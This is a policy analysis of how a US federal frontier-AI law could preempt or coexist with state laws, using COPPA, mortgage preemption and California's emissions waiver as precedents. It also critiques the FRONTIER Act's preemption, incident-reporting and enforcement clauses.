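Twenty-three state attorneys general told the US Commerce Department in 2023 that they should share enforcement of any federal AI regime. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from states and territories asked Congress to reject a ban on state AI laws and to work with the states on federal rules, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

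The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 already works this way. It stops websites and apps from collecting personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The FTC writes the detailed rule. If a state attorney general believes that a company has broken it and harmed residents, the process runs as follows:

1. The state sends the FTC notice and a copy of its complaint, normally before filing.
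2. The state sues in federal court for an order to stop, or for compensation for its residents.
3. The FTC may join the case and be heard on every issue.
4. If the FTC has already sued the same company over the same rule, the state has to wait until that case ends.

States have used this power sparingly. Texas brought the first state case in December 2007, more than seven years after the rule took effect. New Jersey and New Mexico later sued app makers, and New York brought several cases. In 2019 New York and the FTC settled with YouTube for $170 million, of which the state received $34 million. In the largest joint effort, 33 states sued Meta in October 2023 and included claims under the children's privacy rule.

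That record weakens the usual objection that fifty state prosecutors would file too many lawsuits against companies. It also suggests that concurrent enforcement is a poor substitute for state law. A state's own consumer statute usually offers civil penalties and a local court, while the children's privacy act gives states neither. Smaller states may also lack the staff for a federal technology case. Concurrent enforcement seems most useful when a large state sues with the federal agency, or when many states share the work.

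The draft Great American AI Act would let state attorneys general seek injunctions. But it would send incident reports to the federal centre, so a state might not learn of failures it could sue over.

### What to ask for

A government that bears the harm could make these four requests to whoever is drafting the national law. The deadlines are based on existing rules, and the numbers are negotiable.

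1. **Events.** The company reports any death, hospital admission or emergency call-out that it has reason to think its system contributed to, and any loss of control over a system that reaches outside its tests. One victim is enough. It reports near misses as quarterly totals.
2. **Deadline.** It gives a warning within 24 hours if people are still in danger, a first report within 72 hours otherwise, and a full account within 15 days. If it learns that an earlier report left something out, it corrects the report within a day. An omission breaks the rule whether or not anyone intended it.
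3. **Recipient.** The same report goes at the same time to the national regulator and to a named office in each province or state where the harm occurred. That office may share it with police, hospitals, cities and neighbouring governments. The public sees yearly totals.
4. **Follow-up.** The local office can demand the original logs or video and put questions that the company must answer within ten days. It can ask the national regulator to investigate and receive written reasons if the regulator declines. If nothing has happened after 60 days, the state or province can enforce the national rule itself, with civil penalties, and use the records in a cost recovery suit.

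Companies will object that logs contain private conversations and trade secrets. The drafter can address much of this objection by removing users' names from routine reports and keeping technical details confidential, as long as confidentiality does not cover the fact that an incident happened. The 24-hour warning still needs to name the user, because police need to know who the person is to protect others.

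If the upper tier will grant only part of the list, the third request and the right to original records are more useful than the power to sue. A state that has the evidence can often bring a case under its own consumer or negligence law, but it can do little with a right to enforce the national rule if it does not know what happened.

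## Judging a proposed division of powers

A national statute could give a state incident reports and a share in enforcement, yet still override the state's own AI laws. Drafters have five main ways to write the clause that decides whether state laws survive, and they can combine them. Suppose a national law requires AI companies to report any death linked to their systems within 15 days, while one state already requires a report within 72 hours and covers hospital admissions as well.

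| Design | How it works | Effect on the state's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The national rule is also the maximum | The state cannot enforce any of it |
| Floor | The national rule is the minimum | All of it stands, and a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both governments |
| One-to-one replacement | A state rule gives way only where an equivalent national duty is in force | The rule on deaths gives way if 15 days counts as equivalent; the rule on hospital admissions stands |
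| Sunset | A ban on state rules ends on a fixed date | The state has to wait, and may then enforce it again |
| Waiver | The national regulator may exempt a state from the ban | It stands if the state applies and passes the test |

Replacement sounds the fairest, but its fairness depends on who judges whether two duties are equivalent and on what happens before the national duty starts. Bans with sunset dates have often outlasted them. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it displaced parts of state credit-reporting law until 2004, then removed the end date in 2003. A state that accepts a sunset date should plan for the ban to continue past it.

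A waiver can also let the law of a lower tier of government displace the national one, as Canada's federal privacy exemption does for provinces with similar laws.

### What happened when banks escaped state mortgage laws

After North Carolina acted in 1999, more than two dozen states passed laws against predatory lending, meaning home loans with terms so harsh that borrowers are likely to lose their homes. The laws typically restricted fees and early-repayment penalties on expensive loans, and the stronger ones made lenders check that borrowers could repay. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from most of these rules. It replaced them with a general ban on lending based mainly on a home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay.

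The OCC had a reasonable case. National banks faced a different definition of a high-cost loan in each state, and some state laws had unintended effects. Georgia's 2002 law could make investors liable for a lender's misconduct, so in early 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's stopped rating securities that contained Georgia loans. The legislature weakened the law within weeks.

The exemption applied to some lenders and not others, and it mattered only in states with strong laws, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White, compares national banks' loans in states where the exemption lifted a strong law with their loans in states where it changed nothing. It also examines mortgage companies that stayed under state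 law throughout. The default risk of national banks' loans rose by 11 percent where the exemption lifted a strong law and by 4 percent where it changed nothing.

The 4 percent is an estimate of how much other factors raised the risk of national banks' loans in those years, and subtracting it attributes about seven points to the exemption. If 100 of every 1,000 loans would have failed anyway, the exemption added about seven failures.

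John Dugan, who headed the OCC, argued that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only about a tenth of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2006, and that the states had failed to control the mortgage companies that made the worst ones. This is a good argument against blaming preemption for the whole foreclosure crisis, but not against the narrower finding that the exempted loans defaulted more often.

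The comparison has a weakness, because lenders could choose their regulator. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched to national charters in 2004, so the group of national banks changed in the same year as the rules. Later work supports the same conclusion, however. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks made more loans with early-repayment penalties in the states whose laws no longer bound them. Competitors still under state law then loosened their own terms.

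Congress reversed much of the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The OCC may now displace a state's consumer finance law only case by case and on substantial evidence, mainly where the law significantly interferes with a bank's powers. The banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption altogether. Congress also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and made its rules a minimum, so a state law that gives consumers more protection is valid. The Bureau can rule on whether a particular law does. If a majority of states pass resolutions asking for a new rule, the Bureau must propose one.

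The floor mattered again in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff, because borrowers still had state laws that their attorneys general could enforce. After 2004, by contrast, a borrower from a national bank in Georgia had mostly depended on the OCC.

### California's waiver for car emissions

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which had the worst smog and had already begun to regulate exhausts. The procedure for using the exception favours California, which decides for itself whether its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then waive the ban unless California's decision was arbitrary, the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or manufacturers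 could not comply in the time allowed.

Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. No state may write a third version, so a car maker never faces more than two sets of rules. More than a dozen states have adopted at least some of California's standards.

The arrangement let one state test what the rest of the country might need. Volvo fitted a three-way catalytic converter, which removes three pollutants at once, to cars it sold in California in the 1977 model year. Within a few years, federal limits had led carmakers to put the device in most new American cars.

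However, a waiver depends on the continued goodwill of the higher level of government. The EPA refused California's greenhouse gas standards in 2008, approved them in 2009, withdrew the approval in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In December 2024 it approved a California rule requiring 35 percent of new cars in the 2026 model year, and all by 2035, to be electric, hydrogen or plug-in hybrid. Eleven other states had adopted that rule.

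In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel the approval under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent agency rule. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both advised that a waiver was not such a rule, but the Senate passed the resolution 51 to 44. President Trump signed it on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The act also stops an agency from reissuing anything substantially similar without new legislation, so a future EPA could not simply approve the standards again.

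A similar waiver for frontier AI would address most complaints about fifty different sets of rules, because developers would face at most two. California would again be the obvious candidate, and Vermont could copy its standards without hiring engineers. But a state that relies on a waiver should expect to defend it whenever the federal government changes hands.

### The case for one national rule

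A frontier model is the same product in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as the way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* quotes the sponsors' argument that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". The democratic argument for a uniform standard is stronger than the commercial one. If California sets a rule on how companies train models, the rule also affects people in Ohio, who had no vote in electing the people who wrote it.

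The cost of complying with differing laws depends on how they differ. If one state gives a company 15 days to report an incident and another gives it 72 hours, the company can report within 72 hours everywhere, and the extra law costs almost nothing. If the states define an incident differently and require different forms sent to different recipients, each law adds work while engineers are busy containing the failure. If each regime took two full-time staff, fifty regimes would take 100 people, a small share of OpenAI's workforce but a third of a start-up with 300 employees.

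The federal government also has information that states lack. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a tester may need classified information and staff cleared to see it. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, described a White House order that set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive hacking abilities before release. No state could run such a programme, and fifty smaller state programmes would compete for the same few specialists, as the German Länder feared would happen among themselves.

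### The case for letting states act

States have moved faster than Congress, which has debated preemption since the spring of 2025 without passing anything. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the meantime, California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws. Moving quickly can lead to mistakes, and Colorado's first AI law was so troublesome that the state replaced it before it took effect. But Colorado could correct the mistake itself, and the law never bound the rest of the country.

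Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from state law. It uses California's thresholds for a frontier model and for a catastrophe, and California's requirement that companies publish a safety plan. Its annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Adopting the states' laws implies that the states did useful work, but preemption would stop them from doing more of it.

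The argument from experiment has limits, though. Millions of teenagers talk to chatbots, so a researcher could compare a state that requires crisis referrals with one that does not, much as Ding and colleagues compared mortgages. Researchers cannot make that comparison for catastrophes that have never happened, so if fifty states adopted different rules against AI-assisted bioweapons, the country would not learn which one works.

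Opponents of preemption fear most that Congress will remove state law and put little in its place. In *Sen. Schiff Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, Senator Adam Schiff accused President Trump of trying to preempt state AI laws and "replace them with nothing". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The mortgage case partly supports them, because national banks' loans became riskier even though the OCC replaced the state laws with a general standard that it enforced itself.

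The arguments support national rules on how companies build and test frontier models, but they do not show that those rules must be a ceiling. A company can obey two rules of the same kind by following the stricter one, so a floor gives it most of the benefit of uniformity. A ceiling is easier to justify where state rules actually conflict, or where the burden one state's rule would place on everyone else outweighs the rule's benefits.

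### The bills before Congress

| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most enforcement of laws regulating AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Similar duties without the whistleblower protection, plus licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
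| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No stronger state law | A regulator and outside evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of November 2026 | No stronger state law | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for developers |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | No stronger state law | Federal approval before release |

The House passed the moratorium in a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that it covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, with an exemption for criminal penalties. Senators then tied it to broadband money, and two of them negotiated a five-year version that spared child-safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase courts would have had to interpret.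 One of the two, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. When supporters tried to revive it in a defence bill that November, House members objected in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). The president's order on state AI laws followed two weeks later.

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act took a different approach by offering something in exchange for limiting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft in June. It would have barred state laws on AI development for three years and left states free to regulate use and deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) described the draft as raising the leading state laws to national standards. Critics replied that the ban covered all of AI development,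 including matters on which the draft set no requirements.

The sponsors rewrote the clause over seven weeks. H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, limits preemption to catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill because of this limit, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, thought the bill was an improvement that still needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

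By early December, two new bills, the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act, had joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and notes that none would preempt stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so it matters more that state laws stay in force in the meantime.

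The change may lose Republican support. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. All bills from this Congress lapse in January 2027, when the next one opens with Democrats in the majority, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They could easily return to the July version to win Obernolte back, so H.R. 9925 is still worth testing clause by clause.

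### Does a new duty replace each duty removed?

Section 9 of H.R. 9925 forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" is careless because California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new, and a court would have to weigh that argument against the bill's ban on enforcing existing laws.

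The federal duties on these subjects are mostly as strict as the state ones, and some are stricter. But they start later than the ban, which has no start date and so would apply as soon as the president signed it.

| Duty | Federal version | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes, with minimum contents set by the regulator | One year after signature |
| Report critical incidents | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to the police if lives are in danger | When the regulator sets up a channel, due within 180 days |
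| Yearly audit of whether the company follows its plan | Yes | One year after signature |
| Outside judgment, at least twice a year, of whether the plan is good enough | Yes, for the largest developers | One year after the regulator licenses the first verifier |

If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California would lose its safety-plan law that day, but companies would not have to publish a federal plan until March 2028. The simplest repair is to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, as one supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked Congress to do.

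The ban also applies more broadly than the duties. It protects anyone who builds any AI model, while the federal safety plan is required only from companies that have spent at least a billion dollars on AI and earned more than 50 million over three years. A company with 600 million dollars of annual revenue that trained a frontier model for 800 million in total is now subject to California's heaviest duties. Under H.R. 9925 it would have to report incidents and publish a short report on each model, but would need no safety plan or audit. A start-up with little revenue and two billion dollars of spending falls into a gap in California's rules but would be covered by the federal ones. The regulator may raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

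Protection for whistleblowers is missing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this protection the best part of the June draft and notes that employees could still report dangers to the federal regulator but could lose their jobs for it. California's protection would probably survive, since the ban concerns disclosure by a developer, not by its staff. An engineer in a state without such a law would have to rely on whatever protection general employment law offers.

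The bill leaves states more room to regulate safety itself than its sponsors may have intended, because the three subjects it bars them from regulating all concern information. As worded, it would let a state require models to refuse to help with biological weapons, but not make a company report whether its model complied or have anyone check. A company would argue that the refusal requirement obstructs the federal scheme, and might win.

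Most of the harms in earlier sections fall outside the ban. H.R. 9925 preserves state laws that protect minors, including those that bind developers, so a state could still require chatbots to send asthmatic children to a nurse, though the free-speech objection would still apply. But the bill itself would not help those children, because its federal duties share California's threshold of more than 50 victims.

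### Who decides what is "more protective"?

H.R. 9925 preempts a state rule in any of the three subjects whether it is weaker or stronger than the federal one, so the only dispute left for a court is whether the rule belongs to one of those subjects. The federal rules are therefore a ceiling, though they are modest and narrow.

A bill that spares stronger state laws, as the November revision does, requires some way to decide which laws are stronger. Suppose a state gives companies 15 days to report an incident and counts a single death as one, while the federal law gives them 72 hours but counts only disasters. The federal law has the stricter deadline, but the state law covers more incidents. If a judge compares them clause by clause, the state probably keeps its definition of an incident but loses its deadline. If the judge compares them as wholes, as the Clean Air Act does, either law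 could count as stronger.

The two precedents differ in who judges a state's law. California judges its own emission standards, and the EPA may overrule it only on limited grounds, while the consumer bureau can decide whether a state's law protects borrowers better. A state should prefer the emissions model because it puts the burden on those who want to strike the law down. If Congress prefers to have a federal regulator decide, the bill should at least set a deadline for the decision and keep the state law in force until it is made.

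### Who hears about failures?

Companies would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, wherever the harm occurred. This would be a great improvement for a state with no AI companies, because California now receives most reports and may keep them from the public. "Loss of control" of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so every attorney general who had opted in would probably have received reports of the more than 80 such occasions that California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to.

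Information sharing under the bill is also limited. The bill does not specify whether an attorney general may pass a report to a hospital, a city or the police. Congress and the president would get an anonymous yearly summary, the first by January 2028, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish it. If a company blacks out too much of a verifier's assessment, an attorney general may ask for a review, but the Under Secretary decides the outcome. The bill provides no such review for the yearly audit.

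### Do lawsuits survive?

The bill probably still allows suits against developers, because it leaves generally applicable law in place. But it does not mention damages suits, and courts have read "requirement" to include jury verdicts. A claim that a developer should have commissioned a better audit would come close to a subject the bill preempts. A sentence expressly preserving common-law claims would settle the question. The bill should also provide that passing a federal assessment is no defence.

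The verifiers, the private firms that would judge whether a safety plan is good enough, get much more protection. If a catastrophe follows, they are immune from suits under state and federal law unless wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Only the injured person or a representative may sue, and they must prove this in federal court by clear and convincing evidence. A state that spent 300 million dollars on the emergency could recover nothing from a verifier that had carelessly approved the plan, and neither could a business that lost its premises. The usual defence of such immunity is that nobody would do the work without it, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would address that concern and still give verifiers a reason to examine plans carefully.

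### Who pays if the regulator does nothing?

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules, with no consequence for missing the deadline. The duty to hire a verifier starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one, so a regulator that never issues a licence would cancel the most demanding part of the Act without a vote in Congress. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the bill authorises no money and no special hiring powers for the new office. The fees the office may charge cover only the register of developers.

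Some duties would work without the regulator. The statute itself requires companies to publish a safety plan and undergo an audit, and a state attorney general who has opted in can sue over a breach for up to a million dollars a day. But attorneys general opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary writes none, companies could argue that no state has validly opted in and so none can sue. The federal attorney general could also block a state's case by filing first, or suspend it by filing later.

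The ban on state law would continue throughout, because H.R. 9925 has no sunset. A state would have given up its own rules for federal duties that nobody was enforcing, and would still pay for the ambulances. Adding two sentences to the bill could prevent this. The first should keep state law in force until the matching federal duty takes effect, and the second should revive it automatically if the regulator is more than, say, six months late. The second would also give AI companies, which want a single national rule, a reason to lobby for the regulator's budget.
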